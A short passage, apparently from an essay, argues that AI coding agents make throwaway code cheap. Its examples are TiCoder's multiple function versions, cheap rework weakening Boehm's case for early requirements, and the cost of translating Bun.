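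With agents, clients can also afford to commission code they intend to throw away. TiCoder needs several versions of each function and keeps only one. To check its tests as Li and colleagues did, the invoice client would need an extra correct module and a deliberately faulty one. Few clients would have paid a firm to write either.

Cheap rework also weakens Boehm's case for settling requirements early, at least for small programs. The invoice client could let the agent guess the requirement, notice the £3.99 total and have the module rewritten within minutes. This is less practical for large programs. Translating Bun cost about $165,000, so few clients would order five versions just to compare them.
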